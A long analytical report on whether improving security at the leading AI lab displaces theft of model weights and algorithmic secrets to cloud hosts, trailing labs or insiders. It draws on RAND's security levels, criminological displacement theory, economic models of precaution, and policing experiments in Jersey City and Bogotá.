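# Whether securing the leading AI lab displaces theft to weaker links in the AI supply chain

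## What could be stolen, who holds it, and what displacement means

A handful of companies, usually called labs, train frontier AI models, the most capable systems of their day. These models cost a great deal to build and very little to copy. Other states and rival companies would like to have them without paying for the training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently.

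Suppose a state's intelligence service wants such a model, but the leading lab (the developer with the most capable model at the time) has just overhauled its security and is now too hard to rob. The service still has its staff, budget and orders. It may give up, or it may bribe an engineer, look for a copy of the model on another company's machines, or settle for the model of a trailing lab, a developer some months behind. Criminologists call this kind of shift to another method or target displacement, and have studied it for about fifty years, mostly in burglary, robbery and car theft. How much displacement to expect here depends first on what the thief wants and who else has it.

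### The assets and their holders

The most valuable thing to steal is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. RAND concentrated on weights because they embody all the data, computing power and improvements in method that went into them. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. To run a model without its maker, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the architecture, which is the layout of the network. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent for about 750 words, and a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, pointed out that the thief can also strip out the safety training. Lisa Thiergart co-leads a task force that is trying to make the highest level of protection available to American labs.

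Weights fill terabytes, which helps the defender because a large transfer is conspicuous and few employees ever need to read the whole file. But a working model exists in several copies. RAND analysed five settings separately: training, research, the lab's internal use, serving the public over the internet, and installation on a customer's own premises. In May 2025 Thiergart added that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. Cloud hosts, which rent out data centres, have the weights on their hardware whenever a lab trains or serves a model there. Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, can do much of their work through an interface and hold weights only if the lab hands them over. Trailing labs hold the weights of their own models.

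Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to train and run models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to RAND's 2024 report, explains why a thief might prefer them. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A stolen method doesn't give the thief a working model, but it improves every model the thief trains afterwards. Only a thief with chips, data and good engineers can use it this way; anyone else would have to sell the secret.

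These secrets are also much harder to guard than weights. They are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and a person could pass on some of the most valuable in a short conversation. Former staff therefore still hold them, and any rival that hires from the leading lab holds some of them too. The twenty experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged that even amateurs could exploit former employees. Data contractors, the firms that supply training examples and human ratings, may learn a good deal about a lab's methods from the tasks it sets them.

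Model outputs, access credentials and chip designs also matter. Anyone with an account can collect a model's outputs, and a rival can use them for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The value of access credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, depends on what they open. Employees, contractors, hosts and customers all have some. Chip designs belong to chip vendors and to the AI companies that design their own hardware. Thiergart mentioned an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design. Such documents contain no model, but they help a country that is short of good chips, provided it can manufacture what they describe.

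Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 routes to a lab's secrets, including less secure copies, vendors with access to information, and former employees. A lab can rebuild its entire network without changing these three much. Outsiders can't easily judge how exposed they are, because private contracts determine most of what a host, an evaluator or a data contractor holds.

### Another copy, a substitute, or another method

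A thief shut out by the leading lab can look for another copy of the same asset, most obviously the cloud host's copy of the weights. The thief can also take a substitute that serves the same purpose but is usually worth less, such as a trailing lab's model. Or the thief can stay with the same lab and change the method, for instance by recruiting an insider after an attack on the servers has failed. Some moves combine these, such as covert distillation, which uses a different method against the same lab to produce a substitute model that imitates the original.

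The cloud host and the trailing lab could both be called "weaker links", but they pose different problems. The host holds an exact copy of the leading lab's model, so a thief who takes it gets everything the overhaul was supposed to protect. If the host is easier to rob than the lab, the weights are only as safe as the host. Because the host is its supplier, the leading lab can address this by writing security terms into the contract, encrypting the files, or switching to another host.

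A trailing lab has no obligation to the leading lab, and it may regard heavy security as a luxury for companies with more to lose. But its model is worse. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that training compute grows about fivefold a year and that better algorithms add a gain of about threefold, which together make "effective compute" grow roughly fifteenfold a year. At those rates, a lab six months behind on both counts has trained its best model with about a quarter of the leader's effective compute. That gap may matter greatly to a state that wants to steal the strongest hacking tool in the world, but hardly at all to a criminal who wants a competent one without safeguards.

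### Six forms of displacement, and the reverse

The criminologist Thomas Reppetto distinguished five forms of displacement in 1976. Barr and Pease's *Crime Placement, Displacement, and Deflection* (1990) is the usual source for a sixth, in which a new offender replaces the old one. Hamilton-Smith's *Anticipated Consequences*, a British Home Office paper on measuring the effects of burglary projects, defines all six. The AI examples here are hypothetical.

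| Form | What changes | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The time | Hackers wait for a product launch, when engineers open temporary access |
| Spatial | The place | Thieves leave the lab's main data centre alone and try its site abroad |
| Tactical | The method | A spy service stops probing servers and bribes an engineer |
| Target | The victim or asset | The service steals a trailing lab's weights |
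| Offence | The type of crime | A state that cannot steal the model sabotages the next training run |
| Perpetrator | The offender | Police arrest a broker who buys secrets from staff, and another broker approaches the same people |

The categories need a little adjustment for AI. Hamilton-Smith's definitions count a burglar's move to the next street as spatial displacement, because the place changes but the type of target does not. When a thief moves from one AI company to another, the change of victim matters more than the change of location, so it is better to treat the move as target displacement, wherever the new victim's servers are. Real cases will also mix the forms. *Displacement*, Hesseling's review of 55 studies, gives the example of a burglar who changes neighbourhood, tactics and hours at once. Not everyone accepts the sixth form, replacement by new offenders. The Center for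 Problem-Oriented Policing, an American resource for police, uses "displacement" only for offenders who adapt and treats replacement as something else.

One reason to expect displacement is the "hydraulic" view, which Gabor described in *The Crime Displacement Hypothesis* (1981). On this view, biological, psychological or social pressures drive the offender, so a lock or a camera can deflect the resulting crime but cannot remove it. Gabor noted that displacement also makes sense if offenders weigh risk and effort against reward, because a measure that makes one crime harder or riskier makes others relatively more attractive. The hydraulic view implies that all blocked crime is displaced, whereas offenders who weigh their options move only if the next-best crime is still worth committing.

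A spy service with standing orders to obtain a frontier model seems more likely than a burglar to move to another target after a failed attempt, because its motive will remain and it has the resources to try again. *Mythbuster*, a briefing from the European Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN), argues that displacement is the exception in ordinary crime, but grants that organised groups have the experience, money and contacts to get round local measures, if necessary by moving to another country. Even so, a spy service has other work for its people, and a substitute may not justify the risk of exposure.

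A protective measure can also reduce crime beyond the places, people, offences or times it covers. Clarke and Weisburd named this effect "diffusion of benefits" in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (1994) and traced it to two mechanisms.

The first is deterrence, in which offenders overestimate how far the risk of arrest extends. A bus company in the north of England put live cameras on two of its 80 double-deckers and dummy cameras on three more. Vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet, apparently because the local children did not know which buses had cameras. The second is discouragement, in which the risk stays the same but the effort no longer seems worth the reward. On one British housing estate, the authorities removed coin-fed gas and electricity meters, a favourite target, only from homes that burglars had already robbed. Burglary fell throughout the estate, where burglars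 could no longer count on finding a meter full of cash in any given home.

One AI lab's defenses could also discourage theft from others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend several measures against state attackers, including "canary traps", false documents planted to expose a thief. If one lab announces that its files contain plausible but useless training recipes, a buyer has some reason to distrust stolen recipes from any lab. Deterrence could work similarly. If one lab catches a spy service bribing its staff, the service may become more careful about approaching engineers at other labs, including labs that would never have noticed the bribery.

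### RAND's five security levels

How hard a target is to rob depends on the attacker. RAND's 2024 report therefore defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker each should stop. The effort listed in the table is a rough upper limit for a single operation.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Effort behind one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
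| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, state resources |

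None of RAND's security levels guarantees safety. According to RAND, a system at SL4 can "likely" stop most operations of the kind that level is meant to counter, and one could "plausibly" claim the same for a system at SL5 and the operations it is meant to counter.

The last two rows bear directly on displacement. According to RAND, the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, while SL5-type operations are limited to the handful they give the highest priority. If the leading lab reaches SL4 while everyone else stays at SL3, a state can use one of its few top-priority operations on the leading lab, or it can use one of its 100 or more ordinary ones against a host or a trailing lab and expect to succeed. The overhaul would then have raised the cost of attacking the leading lab directly by up to a hundredfold without changing the cost of the other routes.

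A lab can also protect some assets better than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a second set of security levels for algorithmic secrets, based on defending against the same five types of attacker, and they say a lab might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its secrets. A spy service that finds the weights too hard to steal could then take the same lab's secrets instead of going to another company, since level 2 defences are meant to stop a lone hacker with $10,000.

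### Three meanings of "simply displaces"

The claim that securing the leading lab displaces theft can mean that all the theft moves elsewhere, that some of it does, or that the displaced theft does as much harm as securing the lab prevents. People conflate these meanings, but evidence for one often doesn't support another.

The hydraulic view predicts that all blocked crime moves elsewhere. Hamilton-Smith calls this "total displacement", in which offenders work around the obstacle and crime does not fall at all. This prediction has a poor record for ordinary crime. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 12*, 22 of the 55 studies in Hesseling's review found no displacement, and in the others the displaced crime never equaled the crime prevented.

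Securing the leading lab very likely displaces some theft to other targets, but that is a weak objection to securing it. If the lab blocks ten thefts and four reappear elsewhere, it has still prevented six.

The overhaul would be pointless if as much harm moved elsewhere as it prevented, even if the number of thefts fell. Let P be the number of thefts that the overhaul prevents at the leading lab, and M the number that occur elsewhere as a result. Let h be the average harm from a theft at the leading lab, and k the average harm from a displaced theft. All the theft moves if M = P. As much harm moves as the overhaul prevents if M × k = P × h. Neither equation implies the other. Suppose the overhaul prevents ten thefts at the leading lab. If all ten move to a trailing lab whose model can do half the damage, the number of thefts stays the same but the harm falls by half. If only two move, but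 each does five times the damage, the number of thefts falls by 80 per cent but the harm stays the same. Barr and Pease had this difference in mind when they distinguished benign displacement, such as a move to less serious crimes, from malign displacement, such as a move to more serious ones.

The harm from stolen weights does not add up theft by theft, as the harm from burglary roughly does, because a state that already has one copy gains almost nothing from a second. RAND makes a related point about openly released models: once the weights are public, securing a particular copy no longer has any value. A count of displaced thefts can therefore badly understate the displaced harm. Suppose the overhaul turns away ten attempts by the same state, and nine lead to no theft elsewhere, but on the tenth the state gets the same weights from the cloud host. Only a tenth of the theft has been displaced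 by count, but the state still has the model and can do nearly as much harm as if all ten attempts had succeeded.

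## What economic models predict when one target is hardened

In the usual economic model, a thief multiplies the value of each target's goods by the chance of getting them and subtracts the cost of trying. The thief attacks the target with the highest total, or nothing if every total is negative. *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts …* (Mathews and Lowenberg, 2012) applies this rule to a terrorist who can strike one of two sites or neither, and it works equally well for a spy service choosing among AI companies. The cost of an attempt includes wages, equipment, the risk of retaliation, and the value of whatever else the same people could have been doing.

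### Two firms and one thief

Suppose firms A and B each hold goods worth $90 million to a thief who can make one attempt. An attempt costs $18 million at either firm and succeeds 60 per cent of the time at A and 50 per cent at B. The thief expects a profit of $36 million at A (0.6 × 90 − 18) and $27 million at B (0.5 × 90 − 18), and so targets A.

If A improves its security, it remains the better target as long as the thief's chance of success there stays above 50 per cent. Below 50 per cent, the thief goes to B, and further security at A will not prevent the theft. The thief's expected haul, before costs, falls only from $54 million to $45 million, because B was already nearly as easy to rob.

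In the second version, B's goods are worth a third as much, or $30 million. An attempt on B would now lose the thief $3 million on average (0.5 × 30 − 18), so the thief never tries it. As A improves its security, attempts on A at first only fail more often. Once their chance of success drops below 20 per cent, the thief stops stealing altogether.

| Chance of success at A | Expected profit at A | Thief's choice if B's goods are worth $90 million | Thief's choice if B's goods are worth $30 million |
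|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $36 million | A | A |
| 40% | $18 million | B | A |
| 30% | $9 million | B | A |
| 10% | −$9 million | B | Neither |

A thief diverted from A will turn to B only if robbing B was already profitable, though less so than robbing A. B may be at risk even if its goods are worth much less than A's. If an attempt on B cost $9 million instead of $18 million, the thief would expect a profit of $6 million there and would switch to B once the chance of success at A fell below about 27 per cent. The switch would still reduce the expected haul from $54 million to $15 million. A law article, *"Eggshell" Victims, Private Precautions, and the Societal Benefits of Shifting Crime*, defends displacement because it can reduce harm in this way. The people a crime would harm most tend to take the most precautions, so society can gain when their precautions divert the criminal to somebody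 who would be harmed much less.

### Visible and hidden precautions

The thief in this example can tell how secure each firm is. Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, asked what changes when a thief cannot. In his model, many identical households each decide how much to spend on precautions. A burglar can see iron bars from the street but discovers a safe only once inside. Bars may send the burglar elsewhere, which Shavell calls the diversion effect, and they leave a burglar who breaks in anyway less time to steal, which he calls the theft reduction effect. A safe has only the theft reduction effect, because a burglar who does not know about it is just as likely to choose that house.

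Safes do help the neighbours, though. If burglars learn from experience that most houses have one, burglary becomes less profitable everywhere and they commit less of it. Households ignore this effect, Shavell's deterrence effect, when buying a safe, because one more safe among thousands barely changes what burglars expect to find.

The mathematics is short. Let x be a household's spending on precautions, s(x) the amount a burglar takes once inside, and p the chance of a break-in. The household minimises p × s(x) + x, so it keeps spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. That happens at a different point in each of three cases:

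- One household buying hidden precautions: −p × s′(x) = 1
- One household buying visible precautions: −p₁ × s(x) − p × s′(x) = 1
- All households deciding together: −p′(x) × s(x) − p × s′(x) = 1

Here s′ is the rate at which spending changes the burglar's haul, p₁ is the rate at which a household's own visible precautions change its risk while the neighbours do nothing, and p′ is the rate at which everyone's risk changes when everyone spends more. All three are negative, hence the minus signs.

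The first condition has no term for deterrence, so households always buy fewer hidden precautions than they would if they decided together. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) tested this prediction on LoJack, a concealed tracking device for cars. Households can spend too little or too much on visible precautions, and they spend too much when diversion is stronger than deterrence. For instance, bars on one house may send almost every burglar next door, while bars on every house might only halve the number of burglaries.

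Owners also have a reason to make hidden precautions visible. Shavell's example is a car window sticker announcing an alarm. The sticker diverts thieves to other cars, which helps the owner but may not help anyone else. A lab that publicises its security may similarly divert thieves to its rivals.

Two of Shavell's assumptions fit AI badly. First, he treats theft as a transfer from victim to thief, so the only social costs are precautions and the thieves' effort, and victims acting together would protect themselves too much. But if someone stole a model that can break into power grids, most of the harm would fall on people other than the thief and the victim. Second, he assumes that there are too many households for any one of them to affect deterrence. There are only a handful of frontier labs, and thieves know which one is ahead. The leader alone can make stealing frontier models look less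 rewarding in general, if spy services learn from repeated failure that it has strong hidden defences.

### When several firms hold the same goods

Shavell's neighbours own separate goods, as a leading lab and a trailing lab do. But a lab and its cloud host may both hold the same weights, and a thief needs only one copy. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer analysed what he called weakest-link goods, where everyone's protection depends on whoever makes the least effort, as with a city wall that attackers will climb at its lowest point. Varian applied the idea to the reliability and security of computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding*.

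Suppose a lab is willing to pay for SL4 but its host only for SL2. In the pure weakest-link case, the lab gains no protection by exceeding the host's level, so it also stops at SL2. Both might settle at SL1 if each expected the other to stop there. The party that gains least from each dollar spent on security therefore sets the ceiling, and there are many stable outcomes below it. Varian shows that the parties will reach the ceiling if one moves first and the other can see its choice. Adding parties makes the problem worse, because each newcomer may be less willing to pay for security than all the others. According to Varian, making a party pay for any losses that occur does not generally solve the problem, but a negligence rule can, because a court then sets a standard of care and charges only those who fall short of it.

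*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models how much value a security investment loses when others do not invest. Its main example is an airline deciding whether to screen luggage. Screening catches bombs in bags that the airline checks in itself but not in bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 travelled from Malta through Frankfurt to the plane in London, and neither Frankfurt nor London inspected the bag.

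Let L be the size of the loss and c the cost of investing in security. An unprotected firm has a probability p of suffering the loss through its own premises. If its partner is also unprotected, there is a probability q that the loss comes through the partner. Investing removes the first risk completely and leaves the second untouched. When the partner has invested, the firm should invest if

c < pL.

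When the partner has not, it should invest only if

c < pL(1 − q).

The extra factor appears because, with probability q, the loss arrives through the partner anyway and the firm's own precautions are wasted.

Kunreuther and Heal take p = 0.2, q = 0.1, L = 1,000 and c = 185. If its partner invests, a firm pays 185 to invest too, or faces an expected loss of 200 if it doesn't. If its partner does not invest, a firm faces a total expected cost of 285 if it invests and 280 if it doesn't. Both firms are better off if both invest. But if neither has invested, neither gains by going first, so they will not invest unless something coordinates them, such as a regulation or an industry association.

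The problem grows with the number of partners when a breach at any one of them can spread to all, as in a computer network. With the same p, q and L, a firm would pay up to 200 for protection if it were alone, but only about 70 if it had ten unprotected partners. This amount approaches zero as the number of unprotected partners rises further.

In Kunreuther and Heal's model, if a lab's host has a 50 per cent chance of losing the weights, the lab's own security is worth half of what it would be with a safe host. That is optimistic, because p and q are fixed in the model. A spy service that finds the lab hardened can move its people to the host, which raises q and reduces the value of the lab's investment.

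Kunreuther and Heal point out that a burglar alarm with a sign outside raises the risk to houses without one. If a burglar picks one of five houses at random, each faces a 20 per cent risk. When one owner puts up an alarm, the risk to the other four rises to 25 per cent. Firms with separate goods can therefore end up buying too much visible security, while firms that hold the same goods tend to buy too little.

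### Where a single defender would spend

A government that cares about the whole sector can account for both effects. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) studies how such a defender should divide a limited budget among sites when a terrorist group will respond to the division. *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (Powell, 2009) proves that a defender who moves first should make the attacker's best option as poor as possible. If several sites are then equally attractive, the attacker strikes the one where an attack harms the defender least.

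In the two-firm example with equal goods, the defender should first spend on A until the thief's chance of success there falls to 50 per cent, and then improve security at A and B together. Stopping the thief requires lowering that chance to 20 per cent at both firms. If B's goods are worth a third as much as A's, the whole budget should go to A. Powell's 2007 paper also covers spending that protects every site at once, such as intelligence and border defence. For AI, a comparable measure would be catching a foreign spy ring, which would protect any lab the ring might have approached.

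Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, describes a model, developed with Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson, in which the defender does not know how much the attacker values each target. The attacker sees the defences and picks the target with the highest expected value. In this model, a target can be too secure. Suppose the defender would lose 10 from a successful attack at one site and 100 at another. The attacker values the two sites equally, and attacks succeed 10 per cent of the time at the first and 20 per cent at the second. The attacker therefore chooses the second site, and the defender's expected loss is 20. If the defender weakens the first site until attacks there succeed 30 per cent of the time, the attacker switches to it and the expected loss drops to 3.

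This mostly supports hardening the leading lab. Excess security does harm at targets that matter less to the defender, because it sends attackers to targets that matter more. The leading lab has the most dangerous model, so a thief who leaves it for a trailing lab usually ends up with a less dangerous one. The exception is a thief who turns to another copy of the same weights. Mathews and Lowenberg reach a related result for a state that knows exactly what the terrorist wants. If an attack is going to happen, the state prefers that it happen at a site the terrorist values highly relative to what the state would lose there.

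When each target has its own owner, nobody does this balancing. In Bier's model, separate owners spend more in total than a single defender would, because each spends partly to push the attacker towards someone else. The others respond by spending more too, which creates a "security race". Mathews and Lowenberg cite laboratory experiments by Cadigan and Schmitt in which participants also overspent in this way. The prediction assumes that defences are visible and that each owner protects a separate good, so it could hold among rival labs even if labs and their hosts were underspending on protecting the weights each lab shares with its hosts.

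Whether hardening is worthwhile also depends on the number of targets. When many targets look equally likely to be attacked, the chance that any one will be hit is tiny, and Bier finds that past some number the best policy is to harden none of them. It makes more sense to make attacks in general harder or riskier, for instance through better intelligence or the threat of retaliation. Model weights suit hardening because only a few organisations hold the best ones. Algorithmic secrets are known to hundreds of current and former employees, so they are much closer to the case where Bier finds hardening isn't worthwhile.

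### Why most weak targets escape

The attackers in all these models already know where the targets are. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) tries to explain why most internet users have poor security, yet most apparently come through any given year unharmed. It argues that an attacker who targets people en masse has to make a profit on average. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million customers' dogs would cost far more than the accounts are worth. One very weak victim makes little difference to this attacker, whose profit depends on the effort the whole population puts into its defence. This is closer to Varian's model of a wall whose strength depends on everybody's combined work than to his weakest link.

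Attackers spend much of their effort finding profitable victims. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley imagines an attacker who needs one attempt in 20 to pay off in a population where one person in 10,000 is worth attacking. The attacker must find an observable trait that is 500 times more common among the profitable victims than among everyone else. Such traits are rare, so attackers never find most of the profitable victims. Even a successful break-in may earn little. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief with stolen passwords needs accomplices who will accept the money and send it on irreversibly, and there are never enough of them.

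This does little to protect a trailing lab, because companies advertise their advanced models and thieves do not have to search for them. Herley's argument also covers only attackers who want money, and a state does not need every operation to make a profit. The argument applies better to a lab's employees. Several may be willing to sell its secrets, but a foreign recruiter has to work out which ones, and approaching the wrong person can expose the whole operation. A lab may therefore lose less to bribery than its number of vulnerable employees would suggest. Criminals who want to sell stolen weights would also face a version of the password thief's problem, since they must find someone who has enough computing power to run the model and is willing to buy it from a thief.

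### Four assumptions that decide the prediction

The two-firm example predicts displacement largely because the thief can make only one attempt. A thief who could make two would rob both firms from the start. Hardening A would then protect A's goods without displacing any theft to B, which the thief was already robbing. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers could easily make both attempts. Such a state may already be stealing from every lab worth the trouble, in which case weak labs are in danger whether or not the leader improved its security.

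Budgets also affect whether a defender can make a thief give up. Varian models a contest in which each side compares its cost per unit of effort with what it stands to gain. If the defender has the lower ratio of cost to benefit, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender has to make its maximum effort and still faces attacks. A lab defending its own profits could easily lose this contest to a state that regards the model as a matter of national security.

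Displacement can occur even with an unlimited budget if the goods are substitutes. Suppose B's goods do the same job as A's, so that a thief who has robbed A has no use for B's. The thief then tries B only after failing at A, which happens 40 per cent of the time. If A's defences improve until attempts there succeed only 10 per cent of the time, the thief goes straight to B every time. Bier imagines a technology that makes buildings invulnerable to terrorists but is so expensive that only buildings of more than 100 storeys use it. If terrorists are just as happy to attack a building of 99 storeys, society has gained almost nothing. A spy service that wants any competent model can likewise switch to another lab, but one that wants a particular lab's unreleased model has to find another copy of it.

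A thief also has to notice that a target has become harder. If A's upgrade is secret, the thief keeps attacking A, expecting a $36 million profit but losing $9 million on average, and moves to B only after enough failures to reveal the change. Bier finds that a single defender who has allocated the budget well generally does better to announce its defences, because it can then steer attackers towards less damaging targets or discourage them entirely. Bier also lists cases where secrecy or deception may work better. Attackers may not know which computers hold the valuable files, so decoys can waste their time. Some hackers prefer well-defended targets for the prestige. Some defences can't be divided into small pieces. Air marshals, for example, deter more hijackers when nobody knows which flights they are on.

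Finally, a new target takes time and money to learn. Mathews and Lowenberg assume that a terrorist's fixed cost of attacking is the same at both sites, but a spy service that has spent years studying A's network and cultivating its staff would have to start again at B. In the example with equal goods, B offers a profit of $27 million. If learning about B costs $30 million, the thief gives up after A hardens, even though B is no better defended. But a thief who expects to rob B twice would make $54 million from the same $30 million of preparation, and labs replace their models often enough to make repeat thefts worthwhile. Once the thief has paid to learn about B, B stays cheap to rob even if A later lets its defences slip.

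## Policing experiments and reviews of displacement

In the economic models, a thief who gives up on one target moves only if the next-best target is worth robbing. Most of the evidence on what offenders do comes from studies of street crime. In a typical study, the police focus on a "hot spot", a street or a few blocks with a lot of crime, and researchers check whether crime rises nearby.

### How researchers measure displacement

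The usual design compares crime in three areas before and after one of them, the treated area, gets extra policing. Displaced crime would most probably appear in the catchment area, which surrounds the treated area. The control area resembles the treated area but is too far away to be affected, so it indicates how crime would have changed without the extra policing.

In 2003 the criminologists Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson combined the three in a single number, the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ). Let A, B and C be the number of crimes in the treated, catchment and control areas, with a subscript 0 for the period before and 1 for the period after. Then

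WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀).

The top half is the change in the catchment area relative to the control area, and the bottom half is the same thing for the treated area. Here is an invented example:

| Area | Crimes before | Crimes after | Crimes after if it had followed the control area | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated (A) | 200 | 120 | 180 | −60 |
| Catchment (B) | 100 | 108 | 90 | +18 |
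| Control (C) | 1,000 | 900 | | |

Crime in the catchment area goes from 10 to 12 per cent of the control area's total, a change of +0.02. Crime in the treated area goes from 20 to 13.3 per cent, a change of −0.067. The quotient is 0.02 ÷ −0.067, or −0.3. The last column shows the same result in numbers of crimes. The police prevented 60 crimes in the treated area (P in the earlier notation for thefts from labs) and 18 reappeared in the catchment area (M), for a net reduction of 42. Without the control area, an evaluator would have seen a fall of 80 in the treated area and a rise of 8 in the catchment area, and concluded that only a tenth of the crime had moved.

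A quotient between 0 and −1 means partial displacement. At −1, displacement cancels the whole gain, and below −1 it exceeds the gain. A positive quotient means the neighbours benefited too.

The quotient is meaningful only if crime in the treated area fell relative to the control area. It also gives every crime the same weight, so it can't show whether the displaced crimes are worse than the ones prevented. The result also depends on where the researcher draws the catchment area. If 90 crimes are expected there, the count typically varies by nine or ten by chance, so 18 extra crimes are noticeable. They would be hidden in a catchment area with 9,000 expected crimes, where chance variation is about 95. But a small catchment area misses offenders who move beyond it.

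Later reviews rely more on odds ratios, which are easier to pool across studies. For each area, the researcher divides the number of crimes before the intervention by the number after, then divides that ratio by the control area's ratio. In the example, this gives 1.5 for the treated area and 0.83 for the catchment area. A number above 1 means that crime fell relative to the control area.

### Jersey City

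Most evaluators have looked for displacement as an afterthought. In *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study*, Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues (2010) describe what they believe was the first study designed mainly to detect it, which they had published in a journal in 2006. They chose two sites in Jersey City, New Jersey. Cornelison Avenue was known for street prostitution, and Storms Avenue for drug dealing and violence. They avoided sites surrounded by physical barriers and sites where nearby areas already had so much crime that offenders moving in would go unnoticed.

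The police made a large effort at both sites. On Cornelison Avenue, two officers worked full time, policewomen posing as prostitutes caught large numbers of clients in seven operations, and community groups offered prostitutes social services and drug treatment. On Storms Avenue, a squad of nine narcotics officers worked an area that previously had two officers, and prosecutors fast-tracked cases against 21 repeat violent offenders. Two rings of surrounding streets served as catchment areas. The officers carried maps of the boundaries and had to justify any arrest outside them.

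Twelve trained observers then recorded what they saw in 20-minute sessions, each on a single block, with more than 3,000 sessions at each site. In the first month, observed prostitution on Cornelison Avenue fell by almost 70 per cent, from about three incidents per session to one. After adjustment for citywide trends, it also fell by 63 per cent in the inner ring and 55 per cent in the outer ring. On Storms Avenue, observed drug activity fell by 55 per cent in the first month. It also fell in both rings, by between 33 and 80 per cent depending on the ring and period, but the rings had so little drug activity to begin with that none of these declines was significant at the 5 per cent level. Public disorder, such as drunkenness and loud disputes, fell significantly in the target area and in both rings.

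Interviews with 98 people arrested at the two sites help explain why so few had moved. Only three prostitutes (9.7 per cent) and six of the 51 people arrested at the drug site (11.8 per cent) said they had moved their business elsewhere. Most lived close to where they worked and felt comfortable there. One woman said she could always find someone to help her in a familiar area. One dealer said, "You can't deal in areas you aren't living in; it ain't your turf." Dealers expected violence if they set up on another group's territory.

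Changes of method were more common. Some prostitutes began meeting clients by appointment to stay off the street, and several worked very late at night or very early in the morning to avoid patrols. A researcher who only counted incidents on neighbouring streets would have missed this tactical and temporal displacement, although Weisburd and colleagues think it probably involved less crime in total than before.

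They offer several explanations for the fall in crime nearby. Some women gave up prostitution. Offenders did not know where the crackdown ended or how long it would last, so they had reason to be careful on the next block as well. The police also took a number of people off the streets for long periods, and some of them had probably been committing crimes in the surrounding rings too. This last explanation limits what the study can show about security measures in general, because a better lock, unlike jail, leaves the offender free to move to another target.

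Weisburd and colleagues also had no comparison sites, so they adjusted for citywide trends using calls to the police. They planned a third site with a burglary problem but dropped it because the police applied the measures inconsistently. The best-known test of displacement therefore provides no evidence about burglary, which resembles model theft much more than prostitution or drug dealing does.

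### Bogotá

A much larger experiment in Colombia gave a less reassuring result. In 2016 Bogotá's new mayor wanted to concentrate the city's resources on its worst streets, and agreed to let researchers choose the streets by lottery. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of assigning 1,919 streets (each a stretch between two intersections) to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services such as lighting and rubbish collection, both, or neither.

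Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) report in an earlier working paper with the same title that the lottery gave extra patrols to 756 streets and better services to 201, including 75 that got both. Patrols spent 77 minutes a day on the chosen streets on top of the usual 92. The city hired no new officers, but each patrol had about 130 streets to cover, so the other streets lost only about a minute a day each.

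The researchers sorted untreated streets into three bands by distance from the nearest treated street: under 250 metres, 250 to 500 metres, and over 500 metres. Crime did not differ significantly between the two outer bands, so they used both as the control group and looked for displacement within 250 metres.

Extra patrols reduced reported crime by about 0.10 crimes per street over the eight months, from an average of 0.74, and better services reduced it by about 0.13. Neither estimate is statistically significant. Together they amount to about 101 fewer crimes. On streets within 250 metres of the extra patrols, crime rose by 0.017 per street, which is not statistically significant either (p = 0.11). But there were 52,095 of these streets, so the estimate adds up to about 872 extra crimes. The nearby effects of better services added about 42 more. The table combines direct and nearby effects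 to give the net result for the whole city.

| Type of reported crime | Estimated net change | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All crime | +813 | −914 to +1,926 |
| Property crime | +990 | −316 to +1,941 |
| Violent crime | −177 | −894 to +347 |
| Homicide and sexual assault (part of violent crime) | −60 | −176 to +56 |

All four intervals include zero. The evidence that property crime and violent crime responded differently is somewhat stronger. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time, or about 2 per cent in a version of the analysis that allows patrols and services to reinforce each other.

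Blattman and colleagues attribute the difference to motive. A pickpocket who sees police on one corner still wants money and can go to another, but a fight that police prevent may not happen later or elsewhere. The mayor's office estimated that fights led to 81 per cent of the city's homicides in 2015. Blattman and colleagues also found that the extra patrols did not lead to more arrests, so offenders remained free to go elsewhere, unlike in Jersey City.

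The central estimates should not be taken literally. They imply about nine extra crimes nearby for every crime prevented on a treated street. Displacement alone can hardly explain this, since offenders would have to commit nine crimes for each one they had abandoned. Much of the increase is more likely due to chance. When the researchers counted the treated streets within 250 metres, instead of only recording whether there was one, the estimated effect of patrols on nearby crime changed from a small increase to a small decrease.

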